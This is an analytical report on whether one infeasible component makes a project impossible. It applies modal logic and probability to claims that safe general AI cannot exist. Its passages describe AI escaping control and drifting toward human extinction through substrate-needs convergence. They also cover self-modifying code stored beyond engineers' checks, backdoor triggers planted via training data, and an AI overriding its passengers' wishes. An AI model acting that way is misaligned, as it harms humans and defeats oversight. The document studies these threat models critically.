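# Whether one infeasible necessary component makes an engineering project impossible

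## What the argument claims and the arithmetic behind it

A conjunctive argument is an argument that an outcome is unlikely, or even impossible, because many separate things must all go right. In engineering, those things are usually components. In this report, a project is a goal that people want to reach by whatever design, and a design is one way of reaching that goal, with its own list of components. A necessary component is a part, capability or intermediate result without which the project cannot succeed under any design.

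Hardly anyone disputes that a project fails if nobody can make one of its necessary components. The disputed claim is that a project with very many necessary components probably contains one that nobody can make, even if the person arguing this cannot name it. Remmelt Ellen, who writes on AI safety, has applied this kind of reasoning to safe general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do most human work without causing human extinction or loss of control. The same reasoning would apply just as well to a fusion reactor or a moon base. It can lead people to conclude that a project is impossible, that it is unlikely to succeed, or that one design for it will not work. Evidence for one of these conclusions may do little to support the others.

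### The deductive form

If a project requires a component that is impossible, the project is impossible. This inference holds without exception in modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". P stands for "the project succeeds" and C for "the component exists".

1. Necessarily, if P then C. (The project requires the component.)
2. Necessarily, not C. (The component is impossible.)
3. Necessarily, if not C then not P. (Line 1, turned round.)
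4. So, necessarily, not P.

The step to line 4 uses the distribution axiom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* lists among the basic principles of modal logic. By this axiom, whenever "if A then B" and A both hold necessarily, B does too. Substituting "not C" for A and "not P" for B gives line 4. Logicians define "possibly P" as "not necessarily not P", so line 4 already means that the project is not possible.

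The argument is valid, so a critic has to challenge line 1, by asking whether every possible design needs C, or line 2, by asking whether C is impossible and in what sense. The two "necessarily"s must also have the same sense, and this is where such an argument most easily goes wrong. Suppose an engineer shows that every known battery design needs a certain alloy, and that physics forbids the alloy. This rules out every known design but doesn't show that physics forbids the battery, because line 1 held only for known designs.

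If at least one necessary component is impossible, the project is impossible, and the proof does not require knowing which component it is. The argument can therefore also be put in probabilistic form.

### The probabilistic form

The probabilistic claim is that the more components a project requires, the likelier it is that at least one of them is infeasible. Infeasible means not achievable under stated limits, which could be known physics, a budget, a deadline or a required level of reliability. Let F₁ stand for "component 1 is feasible", F₂ for "component 2 is feasible", and so on up to Fₙ. The chain rule of probability gives the chance that all of them are:

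P(F₁ and F₂ and … and Fₙ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂) × … × P(Fₙ | F₁ and … and Fₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor after P(F₁) is a conditional probability, the chance that the next component is feasible given that all the earlier ones are. The rule holds whether or not the components depend on one another. No factor can exceed 1, so adding a component never raises the product, and it lowers the product if the new component might still be infeasible when all the others are feasible.

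That much is a theorem, but it only compares a list of components with a longer version of the same list. It gives no reason to think that a project with 500 necessary components is less likely to succeed than a different project with three, since the 500 may all be simple parts such as bolts.

The formula gets simpler if the components are independent, meaning that learning whether one is feasible does not change the probability that another is. The conditions then drop out:

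P(F₁ and F₂ and … and Fₙ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂) × … × P(Fₙ)

This second formula assumes that the components are independent, which they may not be. For example, the chance of drawing four aces in a row from a pack of cards without putting any back is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or 1 in 270,725. Treating the draws as independent gives (4/52)⁴, or 1 in 28,561, which is more than nine times too high because each ace drawn makes the next less likely. For components, the simple product can instead be too low, because whatever makes one feasible may also help with the next.

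What if nobody knows how the components bear on one another? The individual probabilities still fix a range. Write q₁ for the chance that component 1 is infeasible, q₂ for component 2, and so on. Then:

- the chance that all n are feasible is at most the smallest single chance, min(P(F₁), …, P(Fₙ));
- the chance that all n are feasible is at least 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ), or zero if that comes out negative.

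The upper limit holds because the chance that all the components are feasible can't exceed the chance that a particular one is. The lower limit comes from Boole's inequality, under which the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

### Twenty components at 95 per cent

If a project has 20 necessary components, each independently 95% likely to be feasible, the chance that all 20 are feasible is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An engineer who is fairly confident in each part should therefore, assuming independence, put the chance that at least one is infeasible at about 64%. Conjunctive arguments get their force from this calculation, and people tend to find the result surprising.

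Without assuming independence, the same 20 estimates are consistent with a joint probability anywhere from 0% to 95%. Both extremes could occur in practice.

For the top end, suppose all 20 components need the same new material and are otherwise routine. There is a 95% chance that the material can exist. Either all 20 components are feasible or none is, so each has a 95% chance of being feasible, and so does the whole set.

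An example of the bottom end is a project where someone has proved that exactly one of the 20 components is impossible, but not which one, and the evidence points equally to each. Each component then has a 19-in-20 chance of being feasible, which is again 95%, but the chance that all 20 are feasible is zero.

Most real cases would fall in between. If component 1 has a 95% chance of being feasible, and each later component has a 99% chance given that the earlier ones are feasible, the chain rule gives about 78% for the whole set. This is consistent with each component having a 95% chance on its own.

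The width of the range depends on how much doubt the list carries in total:

| Components | Chance for each | Lower limit | If independent | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 20 | 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |

When the components' chances of being infeasible add up to a small total (5 components at 95% feasible, or 20 at 99%), the figure calculated by assuming independence is only slightly above the lower limit. Assuming independence therefore gives nearly the most pessimistic number consistent with the estimates. When those chances add up to 100% or more, the lower limit is zero and provides no information, so the project's probability of being feasible depends on how the feasibility of each component is related to that of the others.

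### Why a low number is not a proof

Suppose a project needs 100 components, each has a 95% chance of being feasible, and those chances really are independent. The chance that all are feasible is then about 0.6%. That is a strong reason not to bet on the project, but it doesn't prove that the project is impossible, and neither would a smaller chance.

The gap appears in two puzzles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* discusses together. Henry Kyburg pointed out in 1961 that in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. If a 99% chance were enough to settle a matter, one could settle that ticket 1 loses, that ticket 2 loses, and so on, and therefore that every ticket loses, even though one must win. In D. C. Makinson's 1965 preface paradox, which uses no numbers, an author has good reason to believe each statement in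 a book but, knowing that authors make mistakes, also has good reason to believe that the book contains one somewhere.

An engineer with a long list of components is in the position of Makinson's author. She may have good grounds both for confidence in each component and for expecting that at least one will turn out to be infeasible. She cannot tell from this expectation which component to worry about, and it does not weaken the case for any particular one. A proof of impossibility might also fail to identify the infeasible component, as in the 0% example, but it would have to rest on facts about what the components are, not just on their number and the probability assigned to each.

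The 95% measures how strongly someone's evidence suggests that a component is feasible. Whether the component can be made, for example whether a given alloy can exist, is presumably a settled fact, so experts may give 95% to a component that is impossible or 5% to one that is possible. Philosophers likewise distinguish what the evidence leaves open from what could really have been so. On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke, gold could not have had atomic number 78, because a substance with that number would not be gold. Yet before chemists had done the research, nothing they knew ruled it out.

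### Whether it can exist, and whether this attempt will work

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States describes a consensus among risk analysts on two types of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is random variability in the system itself, which study cannot remove. Epistemic uncertainty is the analyst's lack of knowledge, which research can in principle reduce. Doubt about whether a component can exist at all is epistemic. Doubt about whether a particular attempt to make one will succeed usually involves both types.

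Repeated attempts can overcome bad luck but not impossibility. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a component can exist, and that if it can, each attempt to build it independently has a 50% chance of success. A single attempt then has a 40% chance of success. Ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to almost 80%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 80%.

Failed attempts are also evidence about whether the component can exist. If all ten attempts fail, the chance that it can exist drops from 80% to about 0.4%, because ten straight failures would be very unlikely if it could. So the two uncertainties affect each other. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that these two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact in engineering applications.

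Someone who multiplies 20 percentages therefore needs to know what each of them measures. "95% likely to be feasible" and "95% likely to work first time" both produce 36%. In the second case, though, a team can raise its chance of success towards 100% by trying again, if it has the money and gets more than one attempt.

### Senses of "impossible"

People use "cannot" in many senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples, several of which matter for engineering. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. You cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. You cannot leave the palace, because the doors are locked. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence clears him.

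The bachelor and speed-of-light examples are impossible in principle, because logic or physical law rules them out whatever the time and resources. The fast plane and the locked palace are infeasible under present limits, which somebody might change. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, a paper in political philosophy, calls the corresponding notions absolute and relative feasibility. His example is space flight, which was infeasible relative to what people knew in the early twentieth century, although no physical law ruled it out. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith use the same pair of ideas in *Political Feasibility*, where a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if people could actually bring it about. As Hamlin reports their account, a hard constraint makes an outcome infeasible outright, whereas soft constraints make it more or less feasible, depending on how likely success would be if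 someone tried.

In a still weaker sense, "impossible" means only that the speaker doesn't know how to do something. In his blog post *On Doing the Impossible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer and researcher on AI, separates "Mathematical proof of impossibility conditional on specified axioms" from "I can't see any way to do that", and admits that he had always used the word in the weaker sense. Yampolskiy (2022) quotes this distinction in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI, and says that he is aiming at the strict sense, with mathematical proofs where he can give them.

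Yudkowsky uses his own history as evidence that the weak sense misleads. In 1998 he told a prospective funder that his plan for a self-improving AI would take "a Manhattan Project and thirty years". A year or two later he thought that a small organisation could usefully begin, though he adds that the strategy was entirely wrong. He had also ignored the problem of making such an AI friendly to humans because it seemed obviously impossible, and later came to see it as merely extremely difficult. This is thin evidence, since it shows only that one person's sense of difficulty shifted as he learned the field, and he still had not solved the problem. It does support the modest point that the lack of a known solution reflects the state of somebody's knowledge, and is least informative in the fields that people understand least. He contrasts this with the perpetual motion machine, where people understand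 gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will run for ever.

Impossibility in the strict sense is hard to establish. Yampolskiy quotes another passage in which Yudkowsky calls an impossibility claim a universal generalisation over every approach that anyone has thought up or will think up, so a single working example refutes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that when people cannot imagine a proof, the usual reason is a lack of ingenuity, and that showing no proof exists is harder than finding one. Impossibility claims can still be proved, as when mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime number. Anyone disputing such a claim therefore has to engage with its proof rather than reply that "you can't prove a negative".

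### Feasible apart, infeasible together

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that if every component is feasible, all of them together are too, which can be false. Suppose a project has a budget of $100 million and 20 necessary components that cost $6 million each. Any one component fits within the budget, and so do any 16 together, at $96 million, but all 20 cost $120 million. The project is therefore infeasible, even though each component is feasible on its own and none of the costs are uncertain.

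Hamlin calls actions co-feasible when people can carry out all of them together, and he warns that checking actions one at a time will miss conflicts between them. Economists illustrate this with a production possibility frontier, the boundary around all the combinations of goods that given resources and technology can produce. A combination may lie outside the boundary even if each good could be produced in quantity on its own. Money is the simplest case, but components can also compete for weight, electrical power or the same six months of a specialist's time. Aims can conflict too, and Hamlin asks whether a fully egalitarian society could also leave people an acceptable degree of personal freedom.

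Even with correct arithmetic, the chain rule gives a misleading answer if the events are defined wrongly. In the budget example, if F₁ means only that component 1 is affordable by itself, and the other events are defined the same way, every factor equals 1. The formula then gives a 100% chance that all the components are feasible, even though nobody can pay for the project. F₁ has to mean that the team gets component 1 alongside the others from the same budget. The factor for the seventeenth component, given the first sixteen, is then zero.

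The same is true in modal logic, where "possibly A" and "possibly B" do not imply "possibly both". A door can be open and can be shut, but it cannot be both at once. So when every component is necessary, the project's chance of being feasible is at most the chance that each component is feasible on its own, and conflicts between components can make it much lower. Another $20 million would remove the conflict in the budget example, so that conflict is not an impossibility in principle.

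### Where the views divide

Everyone in this debate can accept the logic and the probability theory. They disagree about which assumptions to use, specifically about necessity, tolerance and independence.

A component is necessary to the project only if every possible design needs it. All the formulas above assume that the project fails if any one component is infeasible. If another design can do without a component, that component's infeasibility rules out only the designs that need it, and the product calculated for one of those designs may have very little bearing on the project's overall chances.

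Whether a component is feasible can depend on its tolerance, meaning how good it has to be. It may be impossible in principle to build a valve that never fails, but merely expensive to build one that fails once in ten thousand years. Yampolskiy requires complete safety. He argues that the best people can hope for is safer AI that falls short of 100% safe, and that where human existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He grants that a program for playing tic-tac-toe can be fully controllable and safe. A reader who would accept a small risk from advanced AI is asking for a different component from the one he sets out to show is impossible.

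The 20-component project's chance of success can be anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on how the components' successes are related. Yudkowsky says that people who split an outcome into many stages and multiply the stages' probabilities tend to get misleadingly low estimates, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone who argues from a long list of requirements has to show that the probability of meeting each one is still low, given that the earlier ones have been met.

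## The view that safe general-purpose AI needs a component that cannot exist

Remmelt Ellen, the philosopher Forrest Landry and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, identify a specific requirement that they think is impossible to meet. They argue that an AI capable of running itself would stay safe only under control that never fails, and that nobody can build such control. If they are right, the deductive argument applies, and the chances of the other components no longer matter.

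Ellen credits his mentor, Landry, with the technical reasoning and has written several articles that try to make it easier to follow. Yampolskiy works separately and draws on limits from other fields. Landry's version is the most sweeping. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of his dialogue *No People as Pets*, presents any external alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as strictly impossible in the long term. External alignment means that people make an AGI's behaviour fit their interests from outside. The summary predicts that any attempt to use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life.

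### Why Ellen does not presume that a solution exists

Ellen begins with the burden of proof. An engineering problem is a set of requirements that one thing has to meet at once, and he thinks most sets people could write down have no solution. He says people seldom notice this because they mostly hear about problems that somebody solved or is still working on. An engineer's feeling that hard problems eventually get solved therefore comes from a biased sample.

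The claim about "most" problems depends on how one counts them. Most sets of requirements written at random would probably conflict, but engineers choose requirements they think might work together. Ellen accepts that engineers have principles for choosing, though he thinks a lot of engineering is still tinkering and failing. So even if he is right about random sets, it is unclear what follows for sets that people chose deliberately.

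Ellen also distrusts reassurance from the founders of a field. In 1930 the mathematician David Hilbert, who had spent three decades trying to put mathematics on secure foundations, declared "We must know. We will know!" By then Kurt Gödel had found his first incompleteness theorem. Roughly, it shows that if a consistent set of axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a mechanical procedure can list them, there is some statement about numbers that they can neither prove nor refute. When AI researchers call safe AGI possible "in principle", Ellen asks which principle they mean. He adds that few of them have investigated whether the dangers they describe can be controlled at all. Instead, he says, they tend to describe a danger, propose a remedy, find its flaw and start again.

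Hilbert's example shows that a great expert can be wrong about whether a problem has a solution, but not how often this happens. Ellen mentions flying machines and steering a rocket to the Moon as feats that seemed impossible but turned out to be possible. He says that safe AGI could turn out to be possible or impossible, and that he intends his list to make people question an assumption, not to settle the matter.

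Yampolskiy similarly complains that computer scientists normally check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable ones before committing resources to it, yet he could find no proof or rigorous argument that AI control is solvable. He quotes a reply from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who says that in his experience clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible. Christiano adds that early failures are weak evidence of difficulty unless they produce a proof. If AI control isn't a clean problem, he expects it to break up into a long list of relatively easy tasks. A conjunctive argument could then still multiply the probabilities of many components, but there would be no particular reason to call any of them impossible.

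### The five steps of control

The positive argument starts from Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, which defines control as one system's ability to influence another into desired states. He thinks that controlling an AGI in practice always requires a feedback loop. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. He describes five steps in the loop for an AGI and suggests a limit on each.

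1. Detect. Sensors pick up what is happening in the environment and inside the hardware. But sensors sit in particular places while effects spread everywhere, noise drowns weak signals, and the system loses information when it compresses what it senses.
2. Model. The system represents the relevant parts of the world. But the world is more complex than the machinery that has to represent it, and the system cannot model code that it will learn later from inputs it has not yet received.
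3. Simulate. It works out what will follow. But in chaotic processes tiny differences grow into large ones, and some computations have no shortcut, so a simulation may run no faster than the events it is meant to predict.
4. Compare. It checks the predicted effects against reference values, such as the conditions people need to live. But somebody has to decide how to weigh very different effects on a common scale, and people's values conflict.
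5. Correct. It acts on the world to remove the difference. But every correction comes after a delay, and local actions may not undo effects that have already spread.

Ellen phrases most of these limits as questions for other researchers, such as to what extent local sensors can detect distributed effects. He says that dozens of impossibility results "seem applicable", which is weaker than showing that one of them applies strongly enough to support his argument.

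He also claims that the shortfalls multiply from one step to the next and that errors then build up over time. If each of five steps deals with 95% of dangerous effects, all five succeed for about 77% of the effects if the failures are independent, and for 95% if every step fails on the same effects. At 99.9% per step, even independent failures leave 99.5%. The steps do multiply, but we can conclude little about the danger from this until somebody has estimated how well each step works.

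Whether control is sufficient also depends on which effects it misses. A thermostat does not track the motion of nearly any air molecule in a room, yet it keeps the room at 20 °C because most disturbances cancel out and each new reading allows it to correct earlier errors. Ellen accepts that no method of control is complete and asks whether the control available is at least as great as the control needed. He expects an AGI to fall short because its missed effects would not cancel out. Some would grow through chaotic processes, and some would help preserve the parts that caused them.

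### How much the definitions decide

Ellen's standard of safety is modest. *Fundamental Controllability Limits* defines an AGI as safe if the conditions it brings about on Earth stay within the range humans need to survive. This doesn't require people to agree on a perfect society or the AGI to obey anyone. His definition of "long term" is more demanding. It means forever in theory and over a thousand years in practice, although elsewhere he has given the practical period as decades to centuries.

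The argument depends mainly on the definition of "general AI". Ellen defines it as a system that senses and acts in several domains and can always modify itself. He infers that its learning process is effectively arbitrary, and that nobody can decide in general whether its builders fully determined its aims. In another article he describes it as self-sufficient learning machinery, meaning a system of hard, artificial parts that learns from the world and needs no people to operate it, maintain it or make its replacement parts.

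This is a much narrower target than AI that can do most human work. People could have software that writes, designs and manages almost everything while they still run the chip factories and retire each system after ten years. That software would be general-purpose in the ordinary sense but not self-sufficient. Ellen placed GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, somewhere between narrow and general AI. He connects general-purpose AI to self-sufficient machinery by forecasting that companies will keep replacing workers with cheaper machines until whole chains of production run without anyone. That could well happen, but laws or owners could prevent it. So AI that does most work does not necessarily lead to machinery that must stay safe without people for a thousand years.

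A similar problem arises over what the AGI is made of. *the convergent dynamic we missed* considers an AGI that moves from standardised hardware to something like living tissue, and replies that it "would not be artificial anymore". That is true by definition. But somebody who wants a safe machine to do most human work may not mind whether it still counts as artificial, and for that person the reply rules out one design without showing that the project is impossible.

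Ellen distinguishes two possible conclusions from limits on control. The first is that AGI is "uncontainable", meaning that nobody can soundly guarantee that the long-term risk of human extinction stays below some acceptable percentage. The second, much stronger, is that this risk approaches certainty. An uncontainable system might never hurt anyone, because uncontainability only means that people can't guarantee its safety. Ellen thinks this is reason enough never to build AGI, because the stakes are so high. A person can accept that advice without believing that safe AGI is impossible. The impossibility claim depends on the stronger conclusion, which Ellen and Landry support with an argument from evolution.

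### Substrate-needs convergence

A system's substrate is the material it is made of. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of essays, sets out a theory that evolutionary pressure will gradually change AGI towards expanding itself, until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. Its author calls a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life "impossible in principle".

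According to this argument, a self-sufficient AGI has to replace its parts as they wear out, so it has to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Copies of hardware are never quite perfect, and the code changes as the system learns, so the parts come to differ. Some of them affect their surroundings in ways that happen to keep them going or lead to more parts of the same kind. Over time, such parts make up more and more of the system.

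According to the theory, machines and people also need different surroundings. Melting silicon for chips takes more than 1,400 °C, and computers work best when cold, whereas people need oxygen, water and surroundings close to room temperature. As the machines change the planet to suit their parts, people can no longer live there.

This argument doesn't require the AI to plan anything, unlike the better-known argument called instrumental convergence, in which an AI seeks resources because they would help with almost any goal it might have. Ellen points out that small dinosaurs had no motive for turning hair-like filaments into feathers. He also compares the process to *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats and become the parasite's next host. A rat is far more capable than the parasite but can't stop it.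 Ellen admits that the comparison is flawed because parts that spread through an AGI need not harm it. He thinks the safeguards would be the burden on the system and that selection would remove them.

Landry estimates that this process would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. That is very fast for evolution, but Ellen argues that the machinery would start with functions people had already built, copy code quickly and accurately, and produce new hardware in days or months. The 500-year figure doesn't follow from these reasons, and a faster process could also give a safeguard more chances to act.

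Selection occurs wherever things vary, copies resemble their originals and some variants leave more copies than others. But the second condition, that copies resemble their originals, needs more scrutiny than it gets in the argument. If factories make every part from one protected blueprint, a part that happens to last longer does not produce more parts like itself. Selection is more likely to act on learned code, since a system may copy whatever it has learned. The strength of selection therefore depends on how the system stores and copies its designs, which engineers can influence.

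The temperature example is also weaker than it looks, because chip factories already melt silicon in buildings where people work comfortably. Ellen concedes that machines can measure and control temperature and pressure locally, but says AGI would need countless other conditions that cannot be controlled. The conditions he names, such as low oxygen, little water and toxic chemicals, are measurable too.

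### The comparison with perpetual motion

Landry calls the idea of aligned AGI a "Perpetual General Benefit Machine", and Ellen develops the comparison in more detail. He imagines a machine that keeps modifying itself in response to the world, well enough to continue running. If only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of changes are safe for humanity, he asks, won't the machine eventually follow an unsafe one?

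A perpetual motion machine fails because it loses usable energy to its surroundings and stops. Ellen's learning machine would keep running but gradually drift from what its builders intended. He expects AI engineers to fail to correct this drift, just as inventors failed to feed the lost energy back in. He knows that no real machine can run for ever, and treats this one as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient heat engine physicists use in calculations. He argues that the longer an AI is meant to stay safe, the closer people come to asking for perpetual control.

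The proof that no perpetual motion machine can work rests on the conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics, which hold for every design. Nobody has found a comparable law under which a machine can only drift further from its intended purpose. A machine can reverse drift if it has energy to use for correction. Cells repair damaged DNA, and a computer can restore a corrupted file from a backup. Unlike a perpetual motion machine, an AGI could draw energy from an outside source, such as sunlight or a power station.

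The fact that few of the possible paths are safe also does little to support the argument. Most courses across an ocean miss the harbour, but ships still arrive because someone steers them. Ellen would answer that an AGI's steering is itself part of what changes. That may be true, but then the argument depends on showing that the steering must fail, and the comparison with perpetual motion cannot establish that.

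### Yampolskiy's argument that control must be complete

Yampolskiy uses the same image when he speaks of a "perpetual safety machine". *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the argument he gave in an interview into premises. The premises are that AI systems will keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will encounter people who want to misuse them, and that a failure that kills everyone, unlike most failures in computer security, allows no second attempt. Guaranteeing permanent safety would therefore be like writing the most complex program ever without a single bug, and keeping it bug-free for a century or more.

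He thinks verification cannot provide this guarantee. He holds that a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can bring people close to certainty but never make them fully certain, particularly if the program can rewrite itself. Such a program could also store part of its code elsewhere in the world, outside what the engineers had checked.

Prediction is the other capacity that Yampolskiy thinks control requires and people lack. In his 2022 paper, he cites a theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He argues that people cannot model a mind more capable than their own, so they cannot regulate one. He deduces his conclusion from limits like these, so a critic would ask whether each capacity on his list is necessary and how good it has to be.

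His own central proof concerns a conflict between safety and control. He asks what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it thinks the exercise would help.

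To show that explicit control cannot be complete, Yampolskiy imagines giving the AI the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order asked. Delegated control fails, he argues, because an adviser wiser than humanity would have different values and would have to impose them on people or replace those people with others who shared its values. The two middle options trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

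The "Disobey!" paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order that someone could put into words. But a machine that replied "that order contradicts itself" would endanger nobody, so safe AI probably does not need to obey every possible order. The objection to delegated control is more serious, because a car that makes every decision leaves its passenger with no say, even if its decisions are always the best ones. Still, the wiser adviser's values could include respect for people's choices, so they need not include overriding people.

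Yampolskiy also describes a compromise in which people trade some of an AI's capability for some control. He writes that such a system could still be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. Many people would call that success, but he doesn't, because he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and rejects partial safety where human existence is at stake. His argument therefore depends heavily on the demand for complete safety. A program with a thousand bugs can still be safe if none of them can cause the harm people care about.

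### How risk adds up over a thousand years

There is a better reason to worry about incomplete safety, which is that small risks accumulate. Let r₁ be the chance of catastrophe in year 1, r₂ the chance in year 2 if year 1 went well, and so on. The chance of surviving T years is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − r_T)

This is again a conjunctive argument, with years in place of components, and the result depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls.

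| Yearly risk | Survival after 1,000 years | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 37% | 0% |
| 0.01%, constant | 90% | 0% |
| 0.1% at first, halving every decade | 98% | 98% |
| 0.1% in year 1, half of that in year 2, a third in year 3, and so on | 99% | 0% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every century | practically 0% | 0% |

A constant yearly risk, however small, makes catastrophe eventually certain. But if the risk halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to only about 2%, so the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. In general, the chance of surviving forever is above zero if and only if the yearly risks have a finite sum and no single year's risk is 100%.

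In the fourth row, the yearly risk keeps falling, but too slowly for the sum of the risks over all years to be finite. Catastrophe is therefore certain to happen eventually, but civilisation still has a 99% chance of surviving the first thousand years. So a proof that risk approaches certainty "in the long term" would not show that catastrophe is likely within a thousand years. Ellen's theoretical and practical definitions of the long term can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine.

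In an early passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says that an impossibility proof might show that an AI cannot modify itself many times while keeping the cumulative probability of failure low and bounded. In terms of the table, someone would have to show that the yearly risk can't fall fast enough to meet that condition.

Ellen and Landry argue that checking the side effects of one piece of code takes several other pieces of code, which have side effects of their own. As the system grows, they add, the number of possible interactions grows far faster than its capacity to check them. Checking also takes time, during which an unwanted effect may spread too far to contain.

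New levels of complexity bring new kinds of error. Engineers fix flipped bits by keeping spare copies, garbled messages by adding checksums, and known viruses by scanning for their signatures. None of these methods finds a hidden trigger planted in a neural network through its training data. A check removes only the faults it can detect, so the faults that spread tend to be the ones it misses. Antibiotic resistance spreads in the same way, because treatment kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the others to multiply.

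These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall by itself, but they do not show that it has to stay high. A safety system may not have to follow every interaction, because engineers can separate the parts, restrict what each can affect, or stop the whole system from growing. To complete the argument, Ellen and Landry would need to show that no design could get the yearly risk below some fixed minimum, or at least below a minimum that falls too slowly for the sum of the yearly risks to stay finite. They have not shown this.

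### Objections and replies

A commenter who debated with Ellen at length thought he had found, at best, reasons to think the problem was unsolvable in practice. He argued that any impossibility must come from particular facts about the real world, because it is easy to describe a simple imaginary world in which a controller keeps up with everything that might go wrong. Ellen replied that in the real world selection works through every physical effect of the machinery, while control works only through the effects that the machinery can sense and act on. This reply relies on a claim about physics and engineering rather than pure logic. That is acceptable, since perpetual motion is also impossible only because of how the physical world works. But evidence then has to settle the matter, and the claim that control covers fewer effects than selection does not show that it covers too few. Ellen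 also said that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development, which someone could accept while rejecting the impossibility claim.

The same commenter suggested that a machine civilisation might learn to leave the Earth alone and use the rest of the solar system, just as children learn restraint when their parents toilet-train them and many Hindus refuse to eat cows although they could use the meat. Ellen answered that children depend on their parents and cows need much the same environment as people, whereas self-sufficient machines would gain nothing from human survival. He added that restraint would have to be almost universal, because even if most machines left, the few that stayed would be enough to end human civilisation.

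The commenter suggested using many independent safeguards, so that the system would become unsafe only if all of them failed at once. Ellen thinks this works for aircraft software, where conditions are fairly stable and engineers know what they are protecting, but not for a system that keeps changing how it works. This objection is fair for safeguards that are designed once and left alone, but weaker for safeguards that people or machines keep revising.

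Another critic proposed leaving the problem to the first AI that is both aligned and highly capable. Before acting on the world, such an AI could design a successor with so much error correction that its instances would practically never become corrupted. The successor would then take control of the world and face no competitors, so deliberate choices rather than natural selection would shape the future. If it noticed that its machinery was becoming dangerous to people, it would change course.

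Ellen objected that this assumes what is in dispute. Error-correcting codes work when somebody knows what the original data were, he said, but an AGI would also have to recognise harmful effects that nobody had defined in advance. The two were partly arguing about different things. Exact copying could preserve a description of the AI's goals for a very long time, which would weaken the claim that its values must drift, but it would not ensure that the AI foresaw all the consequences of its factories. The proposal does not require perfect foresight, though, only that the AI notice serious trouble while it can still act. It does depend on a first aligned AI, which nobody has shown how to build, so it is a possible answer to the impossibility claim but not yet a working design.

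Christiano made a more basic criticism. He said he would welcome a real proof that alignment is impossible, but had not found one in what he called a light reading of Landry's work. Landry had compared his method to Galois theory, the branch of algebra that shows, among other things, why no general formula of the usual kind solves fifth-degree equations. Christiano thought Landry's essay mentioned limits without explaining what they were or how anyone could become confident in them. He thought its theorems served at most as an allegory, and that most scientists would take the writing for the work of a crank. He added that having a child also changes the world in unpredictable ways, so Landry would need to explain what makes building an AI different.

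Ellen replied that a child consists of the same organic material as other people and stops growing, while an AGI would be artificial and could keep expanding. He also accused Christiano of a double standard, because nobody had demanded a proof when Christiano once wrote that it felt to him as though it should be possible to avoid the worst kinds of misalignment. Ellen said that Gödel's theorem was hard to follow too, and that a busy reader might have dismissed a short summary of it.

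The charge of a double standard is partly fair, because an intuition that a problem is solvable is no proof either. But Landry claimed complete certainty, which needs far more support than the feeling Christiano reported. Gödel also published his proof, so other mathematicians could check it line by line, however difficult they found it. Christiano asked for a link to an explicit proof if one existed. Ellen's best-known article on the subject leaves out formal reasoning to keep the article short.

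Both men could find some support in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of substrate-needs convergence that Ellen helped to edit. Its author takes no position on whether the argument is true, but reports misunderstanding the central claim at first and becoming less sceptical after understanding it better.

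## The view that many required steps make success unlikely but not impossible

Ellen, Landry and Yampolskiy argue that one requirement is impossible to meet. In other conjunctive arguments, each of the many required steps could succeed, but all of them together probably won't, or won't in time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make a detailed numerical case of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and estimate the probability at 0.4%. They forecast what AI will be able to do by 2043, not whether it will be safe. Yudkowsky addresses safety in "AGI Ruin", an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argues that people will have to solve many problems before a deadline and without a second chance. All three writers state plainly that the goal is possible.

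### Ten steps to transformative AGI

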